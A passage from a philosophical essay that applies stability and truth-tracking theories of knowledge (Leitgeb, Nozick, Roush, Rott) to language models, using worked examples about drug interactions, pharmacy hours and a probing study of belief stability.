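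Suppose a man reads the pharmacy's page and sets his threshold at 0.75. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the page is current, in which case the pharmacy is certainly open on Sundays, and a 30 percent chance that it is out of date, in which case the odds are even. The probability that the pharmacy is open is then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85,

which is high enough for belief on the Lockean thesis. But he has not ruled out that the page is out of date, and on that supposition the probability falls to 0.5. According to Leitgeb, he should not believe that the pharmacy is open. If he phones and learns that the page is current, the possibility that undermined the belief is gone.

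The stronger requirement also keeps beliefs consistent. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing. Under the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.95, a person should believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. On Leitgeb's theory, a person who thinks that ticket 2 might win cannot believe that ticket 1 will lose, because they must also leave open that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and if so, ticket 1 has only a 50 percent chance of losing. The same reasoning applies to every pair of tickets, so the person should think each ticket very likely to lose without believing outright that it will.

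The theory is strict because a single troublesome x disqualifies a belief. It also assumes that S has probabilities that obey the usual laws, which we can't take for granted with a language model.

### A graded score for language models

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turns Leitgeb's all-or-nothing requirement into a score. In the paper's example, a model assigns equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

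To find out what a model believes, they trained probes on its internal states, using sentences about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Many of the sentences were negations, which Azaria and Mitchell's test sentences did not include. The probes had a third category, "neither", so they did not have to label every sentence true or false. They learned this category from sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

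The researchers then calculated the score in four steps:

1. For each new sentence, the probe gives probabilities for true, false and neither, which add up to 1. The model counts as believing the sentence if "true" has the highest probability, disbelieving it if "false" does, and suspending judgment if "neither" does.
2. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the sentences the model counts as believing.
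3. For each believed sentence p and each other sentence x that the model does not disbelieve, a second probe examines the model's internal state for "Given x, p." The probability it gives to "true" serves as P(p | x).
4. The stability of p, written γ(p), is the share of these sentences x for which P(p | x) stays above t.

As a formula, with N for the set of sentences that the model does not disbelieve, leaving out p itself:

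γ(p) = (number of x in N for which P(p | x) > t) / (number of x in N)

The table shows made-up results for a model that has considered only five propositions.

| Proposition | True | False | Neither | The model counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Warfarin and ibuprofen interact | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | believing it |
| B. Ibuprofen relieves pain | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | believing it |
| C. Warfarin thins the blood | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | believing it |
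| D. Alumil (an invented drug) treats headaches | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | suspending judgment |
| E. Ibuprofen is an antibiotic | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | disbelieving it |

The threshold is 0.55, because C is the weakest belief. E is excluded because the model disbelieves it, so A's score depends on B, C and D. Suppose the probability of A is 0.78 given B, 0.70 given C and 0.48 given D. It stays above 0.55 in two of the three cases, so γ(A) = 2/3, or about 0.67. Suppose the probability of B is 0.79 given A, 0.72 given C and 0.66 given D. All three are above 0.55, so γ(B) = 1. The model gives A and B the same probability, but B is more stable. A would fail Leitgeb's all-or-nothing standard.

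The example also shows a weakness in the score. If the probability of "true" for C were 0.45 and that of "false" were 0.40, the model would still count as believing C, but the threshold would drop to 0.45 and the score for A would rise to 1 without any change in A. In the experiment, thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557, depending on the model and the subject.

### Results for 12 models

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model counted as believing about 600 to 700 of the test sentences on each subject, and they checked each of these beliefs against more than a thousand other sentences. They averaged the scores for each model and took the median across models, which was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical indications. A typical belief about what a drug treats therefore fell to or below the threshold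 for nearly three in ten of the other sentences.

Differences in the threshold don't explain why the beliefs about cities were more stable. For 11 of the 12 models, the threshold was higher for cities than for medicines, which should have made those beliefs harder to sustain. Larger models did not consistently have more stable beliefs, although some of the smallest did especially badly on medicines.

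The strength of a belief accounted for 46 percent of the variation in its stability for cities, 39 percent for medicines and 47 percent for words. The rest was partly systematic, because the same sentences tended to be unusually fragile or unusually robust across different models. This agreement was modest, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. It may partly reflect the wording of the sentences, since the researchers used the same sentences and the same kind of probe for every model.

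A low score is harder to interpret. Most of the sentences in the test are unrelated to each other. Whether a drug called Alumil treats anything has no bearing on whether pentobarbital treats insomnia, so a good reasoner would give the second claim the same probability with or without the first. That reasoner would score close to 1 on nearly everything. A score of 0.71 therefore suggests that irrelevant sentences change how the model internally marks truth, or that the probe is less accurate on longer sentences. It is little evidence of how the belief would change given a real reason for doubt, such as learning that a page is three years old.

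The probabilities also broke the laws of probability that Leitgeb's theory assumes. The researchers checked whether the readings for p, for x and for "Given x, p" could all belong to one consistent set of probabilities. For every model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs were exactly consistent. The typical correction needed was small: 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. But even a small correction can change the score by moving a probability across the threshold.

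### Stability under challenge

A score that comes from a model's internal states is more useful if it predicts what the model does. Dies and colleagues therefore paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability scores. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times without giving any reason to think it was wrong. One challenge was "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?"

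They measured how far the model's support for its first answer moved. If u₀ is the probability of that answer at the start and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its probabilities after each challenge, the movement is

M(p) = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

For example, if the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.85, then to 0.80 and then to 0.90, the changes are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and M is about 0.083. Increases and decreases both count, so a high M does not mean that the model abandoned its answer.

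The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, or 10 of the 12 models in each subject. But they typically moved only one to three percentage points more per challenge. The median difference in M was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. In the other 24 it included zero, so those results are compatible with no difference.

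The 36 combinations aren't independent, because the models come from four families and answered questions drawn from the same sets of sentences. Thirty out of 36 is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than it would be if they were independent. The experiment gives fair evidence that the score is related to behavior, but the relation is too weak for an assessor to predict from the score whether a particular answer will remain stable. How often systems give in when a user keeps repeating a false claim is a separate question.

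### Limits of the experiment

The score depends heavily on the measurement method. The researchers also estimated P(p | x) by probing "x and p" and calculating the conditional probability from the result. The two methods ranked beliefs broadly similarly, but the second pushed most scores close to 1. The figures of 0.88 and 0.71 are therefore useful for comparing subjects within the study, but they are not fixed properties of the models. A simpler probe also separated the subjects less clearly and predicted behavior less consistently.

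Like other probes, these may have picked up a feature that only correlates with truth. If the model doesn't use that feature when answering, the feature fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The challenge experiment provides a little evidence that the model does use it, because it links probe readings to the model's answers.

The models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. They were all open models, so anyone can inspect their internal states, which outside assessors usually can't do with the systems most people use. The test sentences were short and simple, and the models could not look anything up.

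An assessor who can see only the answers could still run a rougher test. The assessor would ask several hundred times whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, each time in a new conversation that begins with a different statement, and count how often the system still answers correctly. Some statements should be irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather. Others should seem to count against the correct answer without doing so, such as "My neighbor takes both and feels fine." This would measure how stable the system's answers are, including any effect of the pages it retrieves.

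### The dogmatist's true belief

Even a perfect measure of stability would not fix the main weakness of the stability view, which is that a true belief can be stable without being knowledge. A dogmatist keeps his beliefs whatever the evidence, and some of them will be true by luck. Suppose a guide picks a road to Larissa at random and refuses to doubt it. If the road happens to be the right one, he will reach Larissa without having known the way, even though his belief was as stable as any knowledge could be.

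Williamson excludes dogmatists by limiting his claim to people whose cognitive faculties are in good order. That is reasonable in a theory about why knowledge is valuable, but it does not help someone testing an answering system, because the test is supposed to find out whether the system forms its beliefs properly.

Suppose a developer worried about lawsuits trains a system until it answers that any two drugs interact. Its answer about warfarin and ibuprofen is true, and the system would keep that answer through every challenge and every added statement, so the answer could have a stability score of 1 and no movement. But the system would give the same answer about two drugs that are safe together.

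A low score can also be a good sign. A system that stops believing a pharmacy's listed Sunday hours when it learns that the page is three years old has good reason to do so. Dies and colleagues therefore treat stability as a description of a model, not as something to maximize. They point out that a wrong judgment that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable. Training only for higher scores could produce a system that keeps its beliefs regardless of the evidence.

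Stability depends on how a belief responds when the believer's information changes, while tracking depends on whether the belief would be different if the facts were. The overcautious system would say that warfarin and ibuprofen interact even if they did not, and challenging its answer, however persistently, would not reveal this.

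## Testing whether a belief tracks the truth

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it depends on the fact in a particular way. The overcautious system's answer does not depend on the fact in that way. Jonathan Dancy reprinted part of the book in *Perceptual Knowledge* (1988).

### Nozick's four conditions

On Nozick's theory, S knows p when four conditions hold:

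1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

The third condition is sensitivity and the fourth is adherence. A belief that meets both tracks the truth. Other authors use these words differently. Nozick himself called the third condition "variation" and used "sensitivity" for the third and fourth together (Becker and Black, *The Resilience of Sensitivity*, 2012).

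Nozick first considered requiring that the fact help cause the belief. He rejected this because of an imagined case in which a man floats in a tank, unaware of everything around him, while operators stimulate his brain. They happen to give him the belief that he is in a tank having his brain stimulated. The fact helps cause his belief, but he does not know it is true. A causal condition is also difficult to apply to mathematics, since it is hard to see how a fact about numbers could cause anything.

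Sensitivity handles Gettier's examples better. In Nozick's version, he has good evidence that a particular one of the two people in his office owns a Ford. That person doesn't own one, but the other, a stranger, does. Nozick's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is therefore true, but he would have held it even if nobody there owned one. The answer about the pharmacy's Sunday hours fails in the same way, because the system took it from the outdated page and would have given it even if it were wrong.

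The case of the man in the tank shows why sensitivity is not enough. His belief that he is in the tank is sensitive, because he would not hold it if he were not in the tank. But it fails the adherence condition, because the operators could just as easily have given him some other belief, and then he would have been in the tank without believing it.

Adherence, the fourth condition, can look redundant. On the rule for counterfactuals given earlier, the closest world in which p is true is the actual one, where S already believes p, so adherence would follow from the first two conditions. Nozick therefore reads it as covering a range of nearby worlds in which p is true. By comparison, the fact that a photon was emitted and went left does not settle whether it would go left if it were emitted.

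A language model can fail this condition by chance alone. If it assigns a probability of only 70 percent to the true answer, there are many nearby worlds in which the facts are the same but the model answers wrongly.

Nozick also applies adherence to an example from Gilbert Harman. Newspapers report a dictator's death, and then every newspaper and broadcaster in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the original report. Nozick says the man does not know that the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had heard them. An answering system that retrieved the first report and none of the denials would be in the same position.

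### Keeping the method the same

The conditions as they stand give the wrong result in a case that Nozick himself raised, which Peter Baumann quotes in *Nozick's Defense of Closure*. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well, to spare her feelings. She would still believe he was well, so her belief is not sensitive. Yet she knows he is well, because she is looking at him.

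Nozick's remedy was to hold fixed the method, M, that S used to form the belief:

- **Sensitivity:** if p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe p by using M.
- **Adherence:** if p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe p by using M.

The grandmother's method is looking at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would not conclude that he was well. What she would believe on her family's word no longer counts, because relying on their word would be a different method. Likewise, if a system answers from a pharmacy's website, it does not matter that the system would have guessed from its parameters if the site had been down.

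This remedy depends heavily on how one describes the method. Becker and Black report that Nozick counted two methods as the same if they seemed the same to the believer "from the inside". There is no agreed way to apply this criterion to a language model, so an assessor has to describe the method from the outside by specifying the model, its instructions and the documents it can search.

The description of the method can be too narrow. If the method is "reading a page that lists Sunday hours", the system will answer that the pharmacy is open whenever it uses the method, so its belief can't be sensitive, even if the owner corrects the page every day. "Searching the pharmacy's own website" is a better description for testing, because it allows the contents of the page to vary, and they should change when the facts do. The result then depends on how promptly the owner updates the site.

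### Roush's version with probabilities

In *Tracking Truth* (2005), Sherrilyn Roush replaced Nozick's counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Her conditions for knowing p by tracking it, as Horacio Arló-Costa sets them out in a 2006 review of *Tracking Truth*, are that p is true, that S believes p, and that

P(S believes p | p) > 0.95

P(S does not believe p | not-p) > 0.95

The first formula corresponds to adherence and the second to sensitivity. Roush also defines belief by betting. S believes p if, with nothing distorting the choice, S would bet at least 19 times as much on p as on not-p. For someone whose bets are consistent, this means giving p a probability of at least 0.95.

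The theory therefore uses 0.95 for two unrelated thresholds, one for how sure S is of p and one for how well S's belief follows the facts. A fanatic might bet everything he owns on p and still fail the second formula completely.

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, lets the thresholds depend on how much each kind of error matters to the person judging whether S knows. Suppose p is "these two drugs do not interact". Believing p when it is false could cause a patient to bleed, while failing to believe it when it is true could deprive someone of a useful painkiller. A pharmacist might then demand 0.99 for sensitivity but accept 0.90 for adherence. Roush also allows S to know things by inferring them from what S tracks.

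Roush uses probabilities partly because similarity between worlds can give too much weight to bizarre possibilities. When you look at a tree, you would not believe it was there if landscapers had taken it away. But you would still believe it was there if a cosmic ray had vaporized the tree and then stayed in its place, looking exactly like a tree. The laws of physics allow this, and the resulting world would be more like the actual one than a world with landscapers, a truck and a hole in the ground. Yet this possibility hardly seems to threaten your knowledge that there is a tree. According to Roush, that is because it is too improbable to matter. For the same reason, someone testing the pharmacy system should worry more about outdated pages than about a forger who has copied the pharmacy's website perfectly.

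### Knowing as responsiveness

Both formulas rest on the idea that people who know something are responsive to the way things are. Roush applies this idea even to logical truths, where the formulas break down. A logical truth cannot be false, so the probability that S believes it given that it is false is undefined. Roush instead looks at how S's beliefs respond to each other. To know that q implies p, S must be likely to believe p given that S believes q, and unlikely to believe q given that S does not believe p. S need not be able to prove or even explain the implication. Llama 3's inconsistent answers about platypuses show a failure of this kind of responsiveness.

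For ordinary facts, responsiveness depends on what else would be different if p were false. Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities and counterfactuals obey different logical rules, so replacing one with the other addresses a different question. For example, a conditional probability corresponds to "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", not to "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

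The same difference arises with drugs. If researchers discovered tomorrow that warfarin and ibuprofen do not interact, the old warnings would still be in the textbooks, and a system trained on those textbooks would still repeat them. But if the drugs had never interacted, nobody would have had reason to write the warnings, and the system would probably have learned that the combination was safe.

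Roush deals with this by specifying which facts to hold fixed when working out sensitivity. She lets a fact vary if not-p would affect the fact more than the fact would affect not-p. What two drugs do to patients affects what textbooks say about them, but the textbooks don't affect what the drugs do. So the textbooks should vary, and a system that learned from them can be sensitive. The pharmacy's page should also vary, but only as far as its owner tends to update it.

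Arló-Costa thinks that such choices play the same role as the judgments of similarity that Roush wanted to avoid. He has a point, since the choice between fixed and varying textbooks decides whether the system passes. Roush's version is still much more useful to an assessor, who can count how often a system answers correctly in given conditions but cannot measure the distance between worlds. Arló-Costa also points out that the probabilities must be an outside observer's, because the definition leads to contradictions if S applies it to itself. This isn't a problem here, because the assessor is an outside observer.

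### How tracking differs from stability

A test of stability varies what the believer hears, while a test of tracking varies the facts the believer is asked about. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival* (2010), Roush uses this difference to answer Meno's question of why people prize knowledge over true opinion. She argues that knowledge is valuable because it tends to keep people in the right state as circumstances change, and sometimes the right state is not to believe. A guide on the way to Larissa should keep his belief about the route if a sophist argues that he has taken the wrong road, but he should stop believing the route will get him there if he finds that road works have closed it. A merely stubborn guide would wrongly keep his belief in the second case too.

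Roush represents the benefits as payoffs in a game against nature, which decides whether p is true:

| | S believes p | S does not believe p |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 2 | −3 |
| p is false | −1 | 3 |

Suppose that p is true today and false tomorrow. Someone who tracks p believes it only today and scores 2 + 3 = 5. Someone who believes p on both days scores 2 − 1 = 1, and someone who believes it on neither scores −3 + 3 = 0. The exact numbers are illustrative, but the correct state must score higher whether p is true or false. Roush argues that tracking is then the only condition on knowledge that guarantees a strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who alone changed strategy would do worse.

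This explains well why tracking the truth is useful in the long run. It is less convincing for a belief that someone needs only once, and Craig made the same objection to the stability view.

### Rott's comparison

Hans Rott's *Stability, Strength and Sensitivity* (2004, reprinted in Brendel and Jäger's *Contextualisms in Epistemology*, 2005) examines how the two ideas are related. On the stability theory he considers, S knows p if S believes it and no true information would make S give it up, even if an all-knowing critic who told only truths tried to change S's mind. Leitgeb's theory, by contrast, tests a belief against everything S has not ruled out, true or false.

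Rott found that Nozick's theory is closer to this one than it looks. Nozick meant adherence to cover situations in which someone questions the believer. His example was Meno, who claimed that he could speak eloquently about virtue, until Socrates' questions exposed his confusion. If such a conversation could easily happen and would make S lose the belief, then there are nearby worlds in which p is true and S does not believe it, so the belief fails adherence. A belief that tracks the truth must therefore be stable if the believer could easily meet a critic.

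Nozick was stricter than the stability theory in one way. He thought Meno would have lacked knowledge even if a sophist's questions had talked him out of a true belief. In the stability theory, Rott's critic tells only the truth, so a system could satisfy the theory and still give up a true belief when users say something false, as they often do.

Stability supports tracking less well. If S's belief that p is not sensitive, there is a relevant possible world in which p is false and S still believes it. A critic could point out that S might be in that situation, and if S had to accept this, S would have to give up p. A belief that survived all such criticism would therefore be sensitive. But Rott cannot see how a critic's attempt to talk S out of a belief would reveal that it fails adherence. He concludes that the relation between the two properties is "far from perfect".

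Even the argument from stability to sensitivity depends on the generous assumption that S gives up a belief on hearing a good reason to doubt it. The overcautious system does not revise its answers rationally, so its answer can be stable without being sensitive. Rott is also unsure that he has the right sense of "might", and he leaves such remarks out of the rest of his analysis.

The two theories also order possible worlds differently. Rott ranks worlds by how plausible S finds them to test whether a belief is stable, while the tracking theory ranks them by how similar they are to the actual world. If S is badly mistaken, S may consider the actual world far-fetched.

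Using the first ordering, Rott proves that a belief survives every piece of true information exactly when S holds it more firmly than any of S's false beliefs. Awkwardly, this means that someone with no false beliefs would know everything they believed, including lucky guesses, and that one firmly held false belief can stop someone from knowing something else.

Rott illustrates the second consequence with a witness who sees a man called Grabit steal a library book. The witness has forgotten his glasses, so he is not quite certain that the thief was Grabit. He is surer that the theft happened at 3 p.m., because he checked his very reliable watch. But the watch had stopped for a while, and the theft took place at 3:30. A critic now tells him, truthfully, that Grabit did not steal the book at 3 p.m. The witness trusts his watch more than his eyesight, so he concludes that the thief was someone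 else.

The witness's belief that Grabit stole the book was therefore unstable, and on the stability theory he never knew it. Rott finds this counterintuitive, since by everyday standards the witness did know. Tracking can give the more natural result. If Grabit had not taken the book, the witness would not have believed he had, assuming the witness would not have mistaken another thief for Grabit. Whether the belief also meets adherence depends on how easily someone might have corrected the witness about the time.

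Rott does not know how to repair the stability theory, but he still thinks it captures an important aspect of knowledge. In *The Stability Theory of Knowledge and Belief Revision*, Mechtenberg (2004) replies that neither consequence is a reason to reject the theory. She suggests that the problem may be in the standard account of how people revise their beliefs, which Rott assumes.

### Two systems for checking drug pairs

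A hypothetical list contains 10,000 drug pairs, of which 200 interact and 9,800 do not. System A answers "no interaction" every time. System B examines each pair and makes some mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 9,800 harmless pairs | 9,800 | 9,506 |
| Correct on the 200 interacting pairs | 0 | 194 |
| Correct overall | 9,800 (98 percent) | 9,700 (97 percent) |
| False alarms | 0 | 294 |
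| Missed interactions | 200 | 6 |

System A is more accurate, even though it never detects an interaction, because harmless pairs are 49 times as common as interacting ones. It would also be perfectly stable under the challenges that Dies and colleagues used, because nothing a user types can change its answer.

To apply Roush's conditions, let p be "these two drugs do not interact", and treat each answer as a belief. For System A,

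P(believes p | p) = 9,800/9,800 = 1

P(does not believe p | not-p) = 0/200 = 0

System A therefore meets the adherence condition perfectly and fails sensitivity completely. All its true beliefs are about harmless pairs, and it would have held them even if the pairs had been dangerous. For System B,

P(believes p | p) = 9,506/9,800 = 0.97

P(does not believe p | not-p) = 194/200 = 0.97

Both figures are above 0.95. They are also above 0.95 when System B warns that a pair interacts, because it always gives one answer or the other and so the two figures swap. If the pharmacist requires a sensitivity of 0.99 for "no interaction", however, System B fails, because it misses 3 percent of the interactions.

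System A's true answers resemble beliefs about lotteries. In *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017), Adams, Barker and Clarke consider someone who believes she will lose a fair lottery because her chance of losing is 99.99 percent. They hold that her belief can be true, reliable and justifiable without being knowledge, because she would have the same reasons for it even if she were going to win. Someone who judged a pair harmless only because 98 percent of pairs are harmless would be in the same position.

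Roush adds that such a person can know that she will *probably* lose, because she would not believe this if the odds were different. Similarly, someone who had counted the pairs on the list could know that a pair picked at random is probably harmless. Even if System A added "probably" to its answers, it would not know that a pair is probably harmless, because it would give the same answer if most of the pairs were dangerous.

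A small test could easily miss the difference between the two systems. If a tester picks 100 pairs at random, there is about a 13 percent chance that none of them interact, and System A will then get a perfect score. Testing 100 harmless pairs and 100 interacting pairs separately would reveal the difference.

A system can pass Roush's thresholds even if most of its warnings are wrong. System B warns about 194 pairs that interact and 294 that do not, so only about 40 percent of its 488 warnings are correct. When it answers "no interaction", it is right 9,506 times out of 9,512. The warnings are less reliable because interactions are rare, and a 3 percent error rate on 9,800 harmless pairs produces more false warnings than there are interacting pairs.

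On Roush's definition, a warning expresses a belief only if System B would bet on it at 19 to 1, and System B would lose heavily if it bet on every warning at those odds. Arló-Costa notes that the definition does not require sensible betting, so System B could still count as knowing that a particular pair interacts. But a user who receives a warning should treat it as a reason to check rather than as an established fact.

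### From many pairs to one

Tracking is a property of a belief in a single proposition, such as that warfarin and ibuprofen interact. Whether System B's belief meets the condition depends on what the system would have answered if those two drugs had been harmless together. Nobody can test that directly, because nobody can change what the drugs do. The example instead uses the rates over thousands of other pairs as estimates of the probabilities for this one.

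The substitution assumes that System B uses the same method to answer questions about warfarin and ibuprofen as it uses for the other pairs. It also assumes that if the two drugs had been harmless together, they would have resembled the typical harmless pair in whatever features influence the answer.

Either assumption can fail without affecting the totals much. Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 pairs include warfarin, and that 30 of these interact and ten do not. System B has learned that warfarin is a dangerous drug, so it warns about all 40. The ten false alarms are among the 294 in the table. For pairs that include warfarin,

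P(does not believe that they interact | they do not) = 0/10 = 0

System B's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen is then no more sensitive than the overcautious system's, even though System B passes both thresholds on the full list. An average can also understate how well a system does on this pair, because both drugs are well known and a system may do better on pairs that people have written about often.

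Breaking down the results by drug would reveal the problem with warfarin, but it is hard to say how finely to divide them. A tester could look at pairs that include warfarin, then at pairs of warfarin and a painkiller, then at warfarin and ibuprofen alone, which is a single case and has no rate to measure. It makes sense to divide the pairs by features that might affect the system's answer, as long as each group is large enough to give a meaningful rate.

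Asking the same question repeatedly gives useful evidence about adherence but none about sensitivity. If a tester asks System B 500 times whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, the results show how often it answers correctly when the drugs do interact. They don't show how it would answer if the drugs did not interact, because the drugs interact on all 500 occasions.

A tester can do better with facts that change. Suppose someone asks a system every week for a year whether a pharmacy will be open on Sunday. The pharmacy opens on 30 Sundays and stays closed on 22. A system that relies on an old page and always answers "open" will be right on the 30 Sundays when the pharmacy opens and wrong on the other 22. These figures concern one pharmacy, so they don't depend on whether other pharmacies are similar, but they do assume that the system and the owner's habits stay much the same during the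 year.

### Four combinations

A system is "stable" here if it keeps its answer when a user expresses doubt without giving a reason. It can be stable or unstable whether or not its answers track the truth.

| | Tracks the truth | Does not track the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | System B, if it keeps its answers when users express doubt | System A |
| **Unstable** | System B, if it reverses its answer whenever a user asks "Are you sure?", but very few users ask | A system that agrees with whatever the user last suggested |

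The agreeable system tells one patient that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe to take together and tells another that they are not, depending on what each seems to think. Because its answers follow its users' suggestions, they would track the truth only if those suggestions did.

The unstable version of System B is the hardest case, because of the link that Rott found between adherence and stability. On Nozick's theory, everything depends on whether a user's doubt is a nearby possibility. Roush's probabilities make it possible to put a figure on this. Let c be the share of users who ask "Are you sure?", and assume that they are equally likely to ask whether or not the drugs interact. System B's first answer is right 97 percent of the time for each kind of pair. When a user asks, it switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The probability that its final answer is correct is then

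0.97 × (1 − c) + 0.03 × c

If one user in 100 asks, this comes to 0.961, and System B passes both thresholds. If one in ten asks, it comes to 0.876, and System B fails both. System B can pass both only if no more than a little over 2 percent of users ask. The same software could therefore track the truth in a hospital pharmacy where the staff nearly always accept the first answer, but not on a public website where patients often question it.

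## Objections to tracking, and safety as an alternative

System B meets both tracking conditions on its list of drug pairs, but most of its warnings are false alarms. This is one reason to doubt that tracking amounts to knowledge. An older objection concerns deduction, which people ordinarily use to extend what they know.

### Knowledge and deduction

Closure is the principle that deducing something from what one knows gives further knowledge. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, works with this version:

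If S knows p, and believes q because p implies q, then S knows q.

Sensitivity conflicts with this principle. Suppose a pharmacy corrects its website whenever its hours change, and a system reads the site and answers that the pharmacy is open on Sundays. If the pharmacy is open on Sundays, it follows that no forged website is hiding a Sunday closure. The system's belief about the hours is sensitive, because if the pharmacy had been closed on Sundays, its site would have said so and the system would have answered differently. But the belief that no forgery is hiding a closure is not sensitive, because if there had been such a forgery, the system would have read it and still believed there wasn't one. On Nozick's theory, the system therefore knows that the pharmacy is open on Sundays but not that no forgery is hiding a closure.

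Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), accepted such results. Being born in a certain city implies being born on Earth, but a world where you were born in another town is very different from one where you were born on another planet, and your beliefs might be quite different too. He also thought the failure of closure explained why skeptical arguments are so troubling. You can't tell that you are not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulates your brain, because everything would seem the same if you were, but you can still know that you are reading a page.

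One drawback is that people would have to accept odd statements such as "I know the pharmacy is open, but I don't know that a forged website isn't hiding its closure." Alspector-Kelly replies that such statements sound less odd when they are about other people. He imagines that he and his wife read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she is getting coffee, he asks the ticket agent whether the schedule has changed and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but he wouldn't say that she knows the schedule is unchanged, since only he checked.

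Alspector-Kelly concludes that Nozick's theory is also inconsistent as written. Nozick accepted that someone who knows p can come to know "p or q" by inferring it, and can come to know any claim logically equivalent to one they know in the same way. But when p implies q, "p or q" is equivalent to q. Someone who knows the pharmacy's hours could therefore use these two steps to come to know that there is no forgery, yet Nozick denied that they could know this.

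Closure also matters outside arguments about skepticism. Roush (2017), in *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry*, points out that if closure fails and nobody can say in advance where, scientists should not automatically trust results they deduce from what they already know. The same would apply to anyone who relies on a system that reaches its answers in several steps.

### Kripke's red barn

Saul Kripke devised a more embarrassing example. In the version in Adams and Clarke's *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, Peg is looking at a red barn in good light. There are convincing fake barns in the area, but red barns can't be faked. If Peg were not looking at a red barn, she would not think she was, so her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if she were not looking at a barn, she might well be looking at a white fake and would take it for a barn, so her belief that it is a barn is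 not sensitive. It seems to follow that Peg knows that it is a red barn but does not know that it is a barn.

Defenders of Nozick reply by holding her method fixed. If Peg infers that what she sees is a barn from its being a red barn, her belief is based on its looking like a red barn, and no fake looks like that. Both beliefs are then sensitive. But Peg has no idea that the color matters. Many philosophers think that a person surrounded by fakes does not know that the one real barn she sees is a barn, and Alspector-Kelly doubts that an unsuspected fact about red paint would change this. The reply preserves closure, but it implies that Peg knows both things when she arguably knows neither.

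It's hard to tell what Peg's belief is based on, but a tester can find out what an AI system's answer is based on by changing one feature of a page, which is like repainting the barn, and asking the question again.

### Roush's repair

Roush restores closure by adding another way to know things. S can know p by tracking it, or by deducing it from other things that S knows. For the second way, p must be true, S must believe it, and there must be claims q₁, …, qₙ that S knows, that imply p, and that S knows imply p. None of them may be equivalent to p. Knowing the implication requires S's beliefs to respond to each other:

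P(S believes p | S believes all of q₁, …, qₙ) > 0.95

P(S does not believe all of q₁, …, qₙ | S does not believe p) > 0.95

If S reasoned through intermediate steps, S must know each of those implications too. The clause is recursive, meaning it can apply to its own results. Peg tracks the truth that she sees a red barn, deduces that it is a barn, and could then deduce that it is a building.

Arló-Costa argues that this repair fails because Roush defines belief by betting. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a politically active woman called Linda. People tended to rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although it cannot be. Other researchers found the same pattern in bets. By Roush's definition, then, someone could believe and know the longer claim, know that it implies the shorter one,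 and yet not believe the shorter one. Requiring consistent bets would prevent this, but everyone would then know every logical truth, which Roush does not want.

A different problem for consistent bettors is that they can believe and know each of two claims without believing both together. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that p and q are both true, a 5 percent chance that only p is, and a 5 percent chance that only q is. Each claim has a probability of 95 percent, which is enough for belief, but "p and q" has a probability of only 90 percent, which is not.

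These examples count against the principle that anyone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q, but not against Alspector-Kelly's version, which applies only when the person has inferred q and believes it.

This reply doesn't apply to Arló-Costa's other example. A grandmother can tell by looking whether her grandson is well, but he has a twin she has never heard of, whose symptoms she would misread. She sees her grandson and knows that the person she saw is well. It follows that if the person she saw was the twin, then the twin is well. She can know this conditional by deduction under Roush's clause, though she can't judge the twin's health at all. Arló-Costa takes this as a reason to doubt that a theory of knowledge should guarantee closure.

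In the 2012 paper that made the thresholds adjustable, Roush no longer relies on the extra clause, arguing that the benefits of closure follow from tracking with probabilities. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* also keeps closure, by requiring S's reasons, rather than the belief itself, to be sensitive. This approach resembles the defense of Peg and faces the same doubt about what she knows.

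### Sosa's rubbish chute

Some beliefs seem to be knowledge even though they are not sensitive. In Ernest Sosa's example, which Melchior (2021) discusses, Ernie drops a bag of trash down the chute in his apartment building. A little later, while walking along the street, he believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this. But if the bag had not reached the basement, it would probably have snagged on the way down, and he would still have believed it was there.

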